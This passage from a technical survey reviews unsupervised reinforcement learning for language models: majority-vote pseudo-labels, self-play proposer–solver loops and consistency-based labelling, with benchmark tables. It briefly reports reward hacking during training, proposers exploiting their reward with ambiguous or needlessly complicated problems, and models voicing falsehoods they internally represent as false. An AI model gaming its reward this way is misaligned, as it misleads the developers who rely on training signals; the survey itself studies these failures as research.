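This formula limits the chance of a wrong label when ρ is above one half, and the chance of a right label when ρ is below one half. A model that is right 60% of the time will produce a wrong majority in about 5% of batches of 65 answers. A model that is right 40% of the time will produce one in about 95% of batches, even though only 60% of its single answers are wrong. In that case, more samples make the label more stable but also more likely to be wrong. When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half the votes, but extra samples still settle the vote on the answer the model gives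 most often.

Without outside information, there is generally no way to tell whether the answer a model would give most often over many samples is right, because right and wrong answers can both win by a wide margin. In one run, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on AIME 2025, and almost none of its pseudo-labels were right. The share of samples agreeing with the majority rose toward 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. Self-Rewarded Training, which applies a similar vote to ordinary training questions, can also collapse. He et al. prove, under simplifying assumptions, that rewards of this kind sharpen the model toward what it initially preferred.

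The researchers also retested ordinary TTRL on five models and reported the score at the end of each run instead of the best score during it. On the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the final scores closely track the starting scores.

| Model | Before TTRL | After TTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 39.5 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.5 | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.6 | 46.0 |
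| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.4 | 76.1 |

With a fixed list of options, few wrong answers are possible, so a model that is usually wrong is likely to give the same wrong answer repeatedly. This is less likely with open-ended questions, where wrong answers can vary more. The same Llama model rose from 40.3% to 57.4% on MATH500, which is open-ended. GPQA fits this pattern less well, since low-scoring models' scores changed by less than 3 points, but those runs involved far fewer updates.

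The paper's remedy addresses only unlucky batches. It trains the model on pairs of answers, one that matches the pseudo-label and one that does not, and makes smaller updates when the vote was close. By the researchers' count, it matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but two of those 24 are ties in which every method collapsed, including this one.

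### Changing how the votes are counted

Other variants aim for a better label or a more informative reward from the same samples. They differ in how they define agreement and how much they weight each answer.

EMPO, the other method from April 2025, clusters samples whose final answers mean the same thing, instead of requiring exact matches (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*). Each sample's reward is the fraction of all samples for that question that fall in its cluster. If eight samples form clusters of four, three and one, their rewards are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, which give advantages of +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32. A majority-vote reward would give samples in the largest cluster an advantage of +1 and all the others −1. EMPO penalises a close runner-up far less than a rare answer, which helps when the runner-up is right. It also skips questions on which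 the answers are too scattered or already nearly unanimous.

EMPO keeps training and test questions apart. On 20,000 unlabelled mathematics questions, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over five benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO with true answers. Training Qwen2.5-7B with EMPO on general questions in subjects such as physics and economics raised its MMLU-Pro score from 32.1% to 50.1%. The untrained model scored 46.8% when its prompt included five worked examples, so most of the MMLU-Pro gain was available without training.

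*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to rephrase each training question. The model being trained answers both versions, and the majority answer to each version becomes the pseudo-label for the other. An error that depends on the wording may then fail to become the majority answer to both versions, but a misunderstanding of the underlying mathematics would probably persist after rephrasing.

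Qwen3-8B-Base trained this way on MATH scored 93.7% on GSM8K, compared with 89.8% using an ordinary majority vote. Training with the ordinary vote on both the original and rephrased questions reached 93.5%, so almost all of the improvement on GSM8K came from having more questions rather than from exchanging the labels. Exchanging the labels helped more on MATH500, adding 1 point for this model and 2.2 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

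The rephrasing version still collapsed when trained on DAPO-14k, another set of mathematics questions. A second version takes its labels from a copy of the model whose weights are a slowly updated average of past weights, so a sudden change in the model does not immediately change the labels. Trained on DAPO-14k with this second version, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 91.9% on GSM8K, compared with 75.9% for the rephrasing version and 64.1% for an ordinary vote.

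In *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), SCOPE weights each answer's vote by the model's confidence in it. It splits the answer into steps at the blank lines, averages the model's confidence within each step, and then averages across steps. Three matching answers with a weight of 10 each would lose to two matching answers with a weight of 16 each, by 30 to 32. This lets a correct minority win if the model is more confident when it is right.

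SCOPE also splits the samples into subgroups and gives each subgroup its own pseudo-label, chosen by a vote over answers drawn at random from the full set. When the vote is close, subgroups can end up with different labels, so more than one answer can earn a reward. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 52.7% with SCOPE and 47.1% with TTRL, a difference of less than two questions out of 30. With only one of SCOPE's two changes, the score was 47.7% or 47.9%, depending on which one. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the share of correct pseudo-labels rose from 25.4% to 30.7%.

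COMPASS adds a score for the reasoning path. In *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025) measure the gap in probability between the two likeliest next tokens. Answers in which this gap stays steady get more weight in the vote. In one example, 204 and 36 tied with three votes each, and the weights narrowly favoured 204, which was correct. The path score is the average gap over the whole answer, with more weight given to the places where the model was uncertain.

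Every sample receives this path score, whether or not it agrees with the majority. COMPASS therefore again rewards confidence, and a decisive wrong answer can earn almost as much as a hesitant one that matches the vote. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 18.3% on AIME 2024 with COMPASS and 15.8% with TTRL, a difference of less than one question. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 3.5% with COMPASS and 6.7% with TTRL. Xing and colleagues suggest that uncertainty in such a weak model reflects general confusion, so rewarding decisiveness reinforces noise.

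### The need for short, comparable answers

All of these methods have to decide when two answers are the same. For most mathematics problems, a short program can do this, since it only has to recognise that forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 are equal. The program compares only final answers, so the reward takes little compute to calculate, but a sound derivation and a lucky guess count equally if they reach the same answer.

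Free text is much harder to compare. For general questions, Zhang, Wu and colleagues first grouped answers with DeBERTa, a small language model with 300 million parameters. It grouped them poorly, and reward hacking was frequent during training. The method worked only after they switched to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to compare answers. That model never judges which answer is correct, but its mistakes can change the reward, so the reward depends partly on training done by others.

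Their choice of questions also shows that the method leaves out proofs, essays and long explanations. They removed any question that contained the word "prove" or "proof", had a reference answer longer than 128 characters, or had no reference answer. So they used reference answers to select the training data, even though the method doesn't need them to compute rewards. Programs are also hard to compare, because two correct ones can differ in almost every line, and comparing what they do requires running them in an interpreter.

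Some questions have more than one correct short answer. If a question asks for a number whose square is 9, and five samples give 3 while three give −3, a majority-vote reward trains the model away from −3. *MS-TTRL* (2026) studies such tasks, where the reward has to identify correct answers without eliminating the less common ones. Most methods still use an answer's frequency to choose the label or estimate confidence in it.

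## Self-play: models that set their own tasks

Training with majority-vote or confidence rewards requires no reference answers, but it still requires a supply of questions. In self-play, the model also writes the questions, acting as both a proposer that sets tasks and a solver that attempts them. The idea is familiar from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself. The rules of Go determine who has won, but no comparable rules determine the right answer to a mathematics problem that a language model invents. Self-play methods for language models differ mainly in what they use in place of such rules.

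### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a Python interpreter. Each of their tasks starts from a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. Hiding one of the three gives a different kind of task:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce it.
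- In induction, it sees half of a set of input–output pairs and a short description, and writes a program that must also work on the other half.

Suppose the program adds up the squares of the numbers in a list. For the input [1, 2, 3], the deduction answer is 14. If an abduction task gives 14 as the output, [3, 2, 1] is also correct, because the interpreter runs the program on the solver's proposed input and checks whether the result is 14. In induction, the hidden pairs prevent the solver from passing with a program that just lists the examples it saw.

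Training repeats the following steps:

1. As proposer, the model sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different one. For deduction and abduction it writes a program and an input. For induction it takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. The interpreter runs the program twice. The task is valid if the program finishes without errors, returns the same output both times and uses none of a list of risky software packages. The output then becomes the reference answer.
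3. As solver, the same model attempts the task several times, and the interpreter checks each attempt. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the right format −0.5, and a badly formatted one −1.
4. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeded.
5. A single update trains the model in both roles. It compares each reward with the average for the same role and type of task, which makes six averages in all.

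The researchers started the process with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, but they note that the model could have started without it.

The model writes the tasks, but the interpreter computes the answers. If every attempt at the deduction task above gives 15, the interpreter still returns 14 and every attempt is marked wrong. For the solver, Absolute Zero is therefore ordinary RLVR on model-written questions. Only the proposer's reward depends on the model being trained, since it is computed from the solver's success rate. A pointless program can earn the same reward as a useful one that is equally hard to trace.

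### How it compares with curated problems

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks, with one answer per question. They compared the results with those of models that others had trained by reinforcement learning on curated problems: SimpleRL-Zoo and Open-Reasoner-Zero for mathematics, and AceCoder and CodeR1 for programming. All the models in the table started from the base, instruct or Coder version of Qwen2.5-7B; Coder was pretrained on additional code. The last column is the mean of the two averages before it.

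| Starting model | Further training | Curated problems | Code | Mathematics | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Base | Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Base | SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Base | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Coder | None | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coder | Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
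| Coder | AceCoder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Instruct | None | – | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| Instruct | CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |

The Coder version of Absolute Zero had the highest mean score of the 7-billion-parameter models compared, 1.8 points above the best model trained on curated problems. But Open-Reasoner-Zero did better than Absolute Zero when both started from the base model. The highest mathematics score, 45.8, also came from a model trained on curated mathematics. On Llama-3.1-8B, self-play raised the mean from 16.0 to 19.2, while SimpleRL reached 20.5. The self-play version of Llama also wrote some reasoning that worried the researchers. Overall, self-play roughly matched training on curated data, which is notable for a method that needs none.

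The instruct model scored 46.7 without this training, almost the same as the base model after self-play. Base models often fail to finish or format an answer, as the experiments with confidence rewards showed, so some of the gain from self-play may come from correcting these failures.

Self-play raised mathematics scores by 10.9 points for the base model and 15.2 for Coder, although the tasks were all about code. Six models trained on curated code gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. That comparison overstates the advantage of self-play, since four of the six started from the instruct model, which was already good at mathematics. The two that started from Coder gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than the 15.2 Coder gained from self-play.

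Larger models benefited more, with the mean rising by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The mix of tasks also mattered, since the base model's mathematics average fell from 38.4 to 32.0 when it trained on deduction alone. Training the model to propose tasks mattered less. When the researchers trained it only to solve tasks and prompted it to propose them, the overall mean was 45.4 instead of 46.8, so most of the benefit came from solving tasks that the interpreter had checked.

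### A vote in place of the interpreter

Many subjects have no interpreter to check a model's answers. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the model invent mathematics problems and takes the answers from its own majority vote. It trains two copies of one base model in turn, a proposer and a solver. After five training steps, the proposer writes 8,000 questions and the solver answers each one ten times. A question stays in the training set if between three and seven of the answers match the most common one, which becomes the pseudo-label. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps before the next iteration begins.

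Self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average over seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6% to 49.9%, according to the main results table. The abstract and other tables in the paper give a gain of 6.5 points rather than 7.3. Training on human-labelled problems raised the average to 50.6%. Training on questions from an untrained proposer raised it to 45.0%, about a third of the self-play gain. On Qwen3-8B-Base, such questions accounted for two-thirds of a smaller gain.

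The labels became less accurate as the questions got harder. To check the labels, the researchers treated answers from stronger models as correct, using first GPT-4o and later Gemini. The table also includes a version in which a single model plays both roles, as in Absolute Zero.

| Iteration | Correct labels, by GPT-4o (%) | Correct labels, by Gemini (%) | Mathematics average (%) | One shared model: correct labels, by Gemini (%) | One shared model: mathematics average (%) |
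|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 71.0 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 47.3 |
| 2 | 69 | 56.2 | 48.4 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| 3 | 63 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| 4 | – | 42.2 | 46.5 | 33.8 | 43.9 |

The two checkers' results differ by up to 14 points, but both show a steady decline. Most of the improvement came in the first iteration, and accuracy dropped after the third. When the same model set and solved the problems, accuracy began to drop after the first iteration. Huang and colleagues suggest that such a model becomes overconfident.

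Bad labels only partly explain when the gains stop. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked at the first iteration, when 71% of its labels were correct, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with 49% correct. The researchers suspect that training only on its own text also makes a model's output less varied. Label quality declines in other self-play methods besides R-Zero. In *AERO* (2026), majority votes were right only 35% of the time by the fifth round. A different way of correcting the labels was more accurate, but its accuracy also fell.

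In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave one model a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic, and trained it both to write problems and to solve them, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. These are the best test scores over 100 training steps, averaged over three runs, so they are weak evidence of the method's stability. Rewarding the solver only for using the right answer format raised its scores to 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on linear equations. For linear equations, this was about 70% of the gain from the full method.

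One of the paper's sample problems shows how a vote can go wrong. The model generated the problem 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, rounded 3.69 down to 3, and answered 235 instead of 235.69. If most of its samples had rounded the same way, training would have rewarded the rounding and penalised exact arithmetic.

For programming, the proposer also wrote five tests for each problem, and the solver's reward was the share it passed. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct rose from 32.0% to 39.1% on a set of Codeforces problems. Like Absolute Zero, this method runs the code, but the model writes the expected output instead of having the interpreter compute it. The interpreter can therefore only check whether the model's program agrees with the model's tests, and a correct program fails if a test is wrong.

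### Which tasks earn the proposer a reward

Each method is designed to steer the proposer away from tasks that are too easy or too hard, but the formulas favour quite different tasks. In the table, s is the share of attempts that are correct and a is the share that match the most common answer. The values assume ten attempts and leave out penalties for repetition and bad formatting.

| Method | Proposer's reward | At 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 |
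|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 1 − s, but 0 if s is 0 or 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| R-Zero | 1 − 2 × (distance between a and ½) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | 1, but 0 if the answers all match or all differ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Zhao and colleagues' reward is highest for the hardest task that the solver manages at all, although they describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. R-Zero's reward peaks when half the answers agree. The paper justifies this on the grounds that GRPO learns from variation in the solver's reward, which is either 1 or 0 and varies most when the chance of earning it, p, is one half. The variance, p(1 − p), is 0.25 at one half and 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9. Chen and colleagues' reward is the same at every level of agreement between its two extremes. Its value at 0.1 also depends on the number of samples, because one match in ten means that all the answers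 differ, which earns nothing, while two matches in 20 would earn the full reward. They used only four samples, so the lowest possible agreement was 0.25.

The difference between s and a matters more than the shape of the curve. When the solver always gets a task wrong, Absolute Zero gives the proposer no reward, but R-Zero gives it the full reward if half of the wrong answers happen to match. The proposer could also earn a high reward in R-Zero by writing ambiguous questions, since a question with two reasonable readings could split the answers evenly. The filter removes questions for which very few answers match, but it keeps those with an even split.

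In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) put R-Zero's formula into Absolute Zero. Validation accuracy ended 2% lower, so R-Zero's success probably does not depend on aiming for a solve rate of one half. Updating the proposer was not essential in Self-Questioning Language Models. With the proposer frozen, the model still reached 93.4% on multiplication and 56.3% on linear equations.

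The proposer's reward may become more important in longer runs. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier methods level off because the proposer learns to exploit its reward by writing needlessly complicated problems that teach the solver nothing. Their method also asks the language model whether a proposed problem would help with the real goal. They applied it to formal theorem proving, where the proof checker Lean verifies every solution, so the model's judgement affects which problems it practises on but not whether a proof counts as correct.

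### Answers from documents and searches

Human-written text is another possible source of answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes SPICE, a method that retrieves passages from a large collection of documents and builds tasks whose answers come from those passages. A passage may contain facts that the model does not know, which neither a vote nor an interpreter can supply. But this check is less strict than running a program, because the model must turn the passage into a question and an answer, and if it misreads the passage, the label will be wrong.

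The same paper proposes giving R-Zero a smaller amount of outside information. The proposer sees a few human-written examples, and the solver trains on medium-difficulty questions written by both people and the proposer. *Dr. Zero* (2026) extends the proposer–solver design to models that answer questions by searching for information, and reports matching or beating strong supervised methods without using any curated questions.

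### Open-ended tasks

Advice, stories and explanations have no single answer to look up or vote on. The first author of R-Zero led one attempt to include them. In the method of Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, the proposer writes a request together with a short hint. The solver answers without seeing the hint, and the proposer's reward measures how much less likely that answer becomes once the hint is in the prompt:

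δ = (1/T) Σ_t [log p(a_t | request) − log p(a_t | request, hint)]

Here a_t is the answer's token at position t, T is the number of tokens, and each probability also depends on the tokens before it. If adding the hint lowers the solver's typical token probability from 0.60 to 0.57, δ is about 0.05. A redundant hint doesn't change the probabilities, so it gets no reward. Penalties discourage long hints and repeated requests. The solver then answers again with the hint and learns to prefer the second answer over the first through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

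However, δ measures how much a hint changes the answer, not whether the change is an improvement. A confident but false hint can also make a correct answer look unlikely, and the solver would then learn from the worse answer. The guarantee proved for a simplified version of the method assumes that such mislabelled pairs are rare. In practice, the solver trains only on the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, partly because a high δ can mean that the hint gave the solution away.

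G-Zero's gains were small. After two rounds, the average score over seven measures of chat, instruction following and mathematics rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.8 to 43.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. R-Zero lowered both averages, to 32.6 and 40.9, although it did better than G-Zero on mathematics for the Qwen model. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests, G-Zero raised the Llama model's score from 24.1 to 27.9 but slightly lowered the Qwen model's.

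*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds a third model, a judge that scores each answer between 0 and 1. The solver is trained to raise its score, and the proposer earns 1 minus the solver's average score on a task. A fixed judge would eventually fail to distinguish between the solver's answers, so J-Zero trains the judge too. To avoid training it on its own scores, J-Zero uses pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how it was made. The solver's answer should be better than the proposer's, since only the solver is trained to answer. An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should be better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

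They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers. It preferred the solver's answer to the proposer's in 88% of pairs at first and about 66% later. It preferred the assembled answers in 21% of pairs in the first iteration, less than half until the fourth, and 70 to 80% later. By Claude's judgement, most labels of this second kind were therefore wrong for the first three iterations.

The table shows averages for Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers used the benchmark scores to decide when to stop each method, so all the results are somewhat optimistic.

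| Training method | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero kept improving for ten iterations, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked at the second. With a fixed judge, it still achieved about 80% of its gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. That judge was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that other developers had already trained on preference data, so much of the improvement came from judgements learned in advance, outside the loop. Only the proposer and solver start from zero data, although Chu and colleagues describe their framework that way. The largest gain was on AlpacaEval, from 6.2 to 28.6, and some of it may reflect preferences that automated judges have in common.

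### Rewarding measured improvement

Solve rates and hints are indirect ways to guess which tasks will teach the solver something. A more direct approach is to train the solver on the tasks and measure whether it improves. SOAR, a method that Sundaram and colleagues introduced in 2026, does this with a set of hard, real mathematics problems. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives its formula:

proposer's reward = accuracy after practice − accuracy before practice

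Both accuracies are measured on the real problems. A copy of the solver practises on a group of proposed questions and then takes the test, after which SOAR discards what the copy learned. Every question in the group receives the same reward. If the test has 92 real problems and the copy solves two more after practising, that reward is 2/92, or about 0.02.

This reward is harder to exploit than a target solve rate, because ambiguous or needlessly complicated questions earn nothing unless they help the solver with problems that somebody else wrote. But measuring accuracy on those problems again requires known answers. The solver never trains directly on these answers, which only influence which questions it practises on.

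This approach takes considerable compute. In the version that *CompassPlay* rebuilt for comparison, each proposer update required 16 short training runs and 17 tests, and 20 updates took 109 GPU-hours. The test problems came from a pool that the base model had failed in all 32 attempts. *GASP* (2026) points out that measured improvement can be noisy or zero when the target problems are that hard. *CompassPlay*'s own method scores each question individually instead of giving the whole group one reward.

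Hard tasks can also leave the solver with nothing to learn from. *SWE-growth* (2026) studied self-play on self-generated repair tasks in real software projects. In 47 of 63 groups of attempts, every attempt failed, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. A separate, frozen teacher model solved some of these tasks. After 12 steps of training on the teacher's solutions, the solver succeeded at least some of the time on three of five selected tasks, all of which it had failed before.

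### New abilities or faster access to old ones

A proposer can keep making its tasks harder, which might let self-play escape the limits of training on a fixed set of questions. Chae and colleagues tested this by comparing pass@k for Absolute Zero's 3- and 7-billion-parameter Coder models with that of the untrained versions. The trained models did better with few attempts but worse with many, as Yue and colleagues had found for ordinary RLVR. Here, though, the gap at large k was not statistically significant. Self-play may therefore preserve more of the range of problems a model can solve than RLVR usually does, but the results give no evidence that it extended that range.

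The proposer did write harder tasks over time, but entropy still fell during training, especially in the solver's answers. It fell more slowly when the researchers froze the proposer. They also argue formally that self-play cannot reach solutions to which the base model gives no probability. This limit rarely applies, because a language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability. The practical limit is whether a correct solution turns up among the samples.

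The theorem-proving results of Bailey and colleagues are more encouraging. In fewer than 80 rounds, their self-play method passed the level where they estimated their best run of ordinary reinforcement learning would plateau. If that estimate is right, this suggests that practising on self-made problems led the model to proofs it would not have found through more practice on the original ones. After 200 rounds, their 7-billion-parameter model had also solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model could with four attempts at each, but this is weaker evidence because the smaller model had far more than four attempts. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) also reports that training on self-proposed tasks with answers from an interpreter roughly doubled a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a fresh exam. Higher accuracy doesn't establish that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't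 solve before, because a model also scores higher if it finds its existing solutions more reliably.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) removed the difficulty by starting from models with random weights, which have no abilities to rediscover. One model, the proposer, writes short programs in a minimal but fully general programming language. A computer runs them, and a second model, the learner, trains to predict their output one byte at a time.

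The researchers first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but this would favor random bytes, which contain nothing to learn. Television static poses the same problem for a curious agent. Instead, they measured how training on each output would change the learner's weights, and compared that change with the direction in which the weights had moved since the midpoint of training so far. Output that the learner has mastered produces almost no change, and random output produces changes in no consistent direction. The highest rewards go to programs that build on what the learner has recently learned.

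Without training on any natural data, the learner became better at predicting text, images, speech, music and DNA. Its error on each followed a power law in the computation spent:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the amount of computation, E is a floor that more computation cannot lower, and A and α are fitted constants. If α were 0.1, ten times the computation would remove about a fifth of the error above the floor. Cowsik and colleagues found values of α comparable to those for models trained directly on natural data of the same kinds.

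Learners improved much faster on programs the proposer chose adaptively than on programs drawn at random from the same language. The proposer discovered programs for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, while a search of 164 million random programs found none. Unlike learners trained on random programs, the self-play learner also picked up new tasks, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers, from examples in its prompt. On text and code, however, training on hand-designed artificial grammars worked better than self-play.

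This is good evidence that a model can gain abilities from tasks it helped to choose, but the learner was not training on a self-generated reward. For each byte it predicted, it saw the byte the program actually produced, which gives far more information than a single reward for a whole answer. The model's own state affected only the choice of programs. The researchers also provided some guidance by choosing the proposer's reward after trying several alternatives and by tuning the training settings using prediction error on real text and DNA. The largest models had fewer than 25 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of the models in the other experiments. Programs can generate mathematical sequences such as the Fibonacci numbers, but no amount of this training can teach facts about the world, such as a person's date of birth.

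## Labels chosen because they are consistent with one another

A majority vote compares several answers to the same question, so it cannot catch an error the model makes nearly every time. Another approach compares answers to different questions. If a model marks one sum as correct and another as wrong, both judgements should follow from the same idea of correctness, so each should help to predict the other. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that searches for labels for a whole dataset that fit together in this way. The labels can be used to train a model directly or to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

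### An earlier search inside the model

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, first used consistency to look for knowledge in a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it reads). They argued that a model trained on human text or ratings may output falsehoods that people believe or fail to notice, even if its activations represent the truth.

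Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works on the activations and leaves the model unchanged. It presents each yes–no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It then subtracts the average activation of each group, to remove the effect of the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. A small classifier, called a probe, turns what remains into two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. Training the probe minimises

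(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when the probe gives one of the versions a probability of 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. When the researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%. But the loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true". The researchers chose whichever side gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing some correct answers.

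### The objective and the search

ICM uses the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. Each item is a claim that needs a label, True or False, and the score of a labelled set D is

U(D) = α × Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled items) − I(D)

Here x_i is a claim and y_i is its label. A base model computes each probability by predicting y_i from x_i and all the other claims with their labels. The sum, called mutual predictability, is high when the labels follow a rule that the model can use to predict them. I(D) counts contradictions under a constraint that people supply, such as that two solutions to one problem cannot both be True if their final answers differ. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

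Suppose the items are these four claims, and the constraint is that A and B cannot both be True:

- A: 17 + 25 = 42
- B: 17 + 25 = 32
- C: 9 × 6 = 54
- D: 8 × 7 = 54

The probabilities in the table are invented. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

| Labels for A, B, C, D | Probability of each label, given the other three | Sum of logarithms | I(D) | Score with α = 1 |
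|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |
| False, True, False, True | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| True, False, True, True | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 | −2.97 | 0 | −2.97 |

The method chooses the correct labels. Labelling everything True is even more predictable, since the model only has to copy the pattern, but it breaks the constraint. Without the constraint, the search almost always ended this way on one of the real datasets. The labels in the last row satisfy the constraint and also follow a simple rule, that a claim is True if its result is over 40. They are rejected only because, for this model, correctness is a more natural meaning of "True" than size.

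Wen and colleagues usually set α to 50, which makes contradictions count for much less. In the example, the all-True set would then win by −12.3 to −21.1. They did find that the penalty alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them as it goes. It cannot try every possible set of labels, so it builds one up step by step:

1. Give random labels to about eight items.
2. Pick another item, favouring unlabelled ones with a logical link to items already in the set. The search can also return to a labelled item and correct it.
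3. Give the item the label that the model finds more likely in light of the others.
4. If the label contradicts another, try every consistent pair of labels for the two items and take the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and falls over time.

A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted when T is 10, but less than a 1% chance when T is 1. The search can therefore move away from a poor set of labels early on, while T is high. Starting from eight wrong labels instead of random ones reduced accuracy only moderately.

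### Comparisons with true and human labels

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 base models and between 2,000 and 2,600 training items per task. The models judged whether answers to questions that invite common misconceptions were true (TruthfulQA), whether solutions to grade-school problems were correct (GSM8K), and which of two responses to a request was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). Without examples or training, they scored 60%, 48% and 50%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

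On TruthfulQA and GSM8K, training on ICM's labels worked as well as training on the true labels. On Alpaca, it worked better than training on labels from crowdworkers. Each crowdworker label used for training came from one person, whereas each test label was the majority view of four people. Some of ICM's advantage on Alpaca may therefore come from avoiding the quirks of individual annotators.

The researchers tested ICM on a task that people do poorly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the task is to say which one the man wrote. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time. ICM reached 80%, the same as prompting with true labels, while prompting with the annotators' labels did much worse.

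In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of these gains. Examples with random labels recovered 53–93% of the gap between an unprompted model and one prompted with many true labels. Such examples show the model what the task is but give it no information about which claims are true. A simple method that fed the model's predictions back as examples and enforced the constraints, without searching for mutual predictability, recovered 83–100% of the gap. On the blog posts, the model scored about 75% without any of these techniques, already well above the annotators.

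They also found that the TruthfulQA constraint leaks the answers, because it requires claims about the same question to share a label if their true labels match. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are among the false answers to the question of which is Europe's biggest city that isn't a national capital. Once the model recognises one of them as false, the constraint requires it to label the others false too.

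ICM may also match true labels only on small datasets. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, training on true labels gained roughly another 10 points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing or fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that size because it required too much compute. Each step recomputes the probability of every label so far, and 256 items took hours on four high-end GPUs. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before the search finished.

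### A reward model without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, labelled 6,000 pairs of responses according to which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". A reward model trained on these labels then labelled the rest of a set of nearly 400,000 pairs, and they trained the final reward model on the whole set. The final model chose the better response 75.0% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels.

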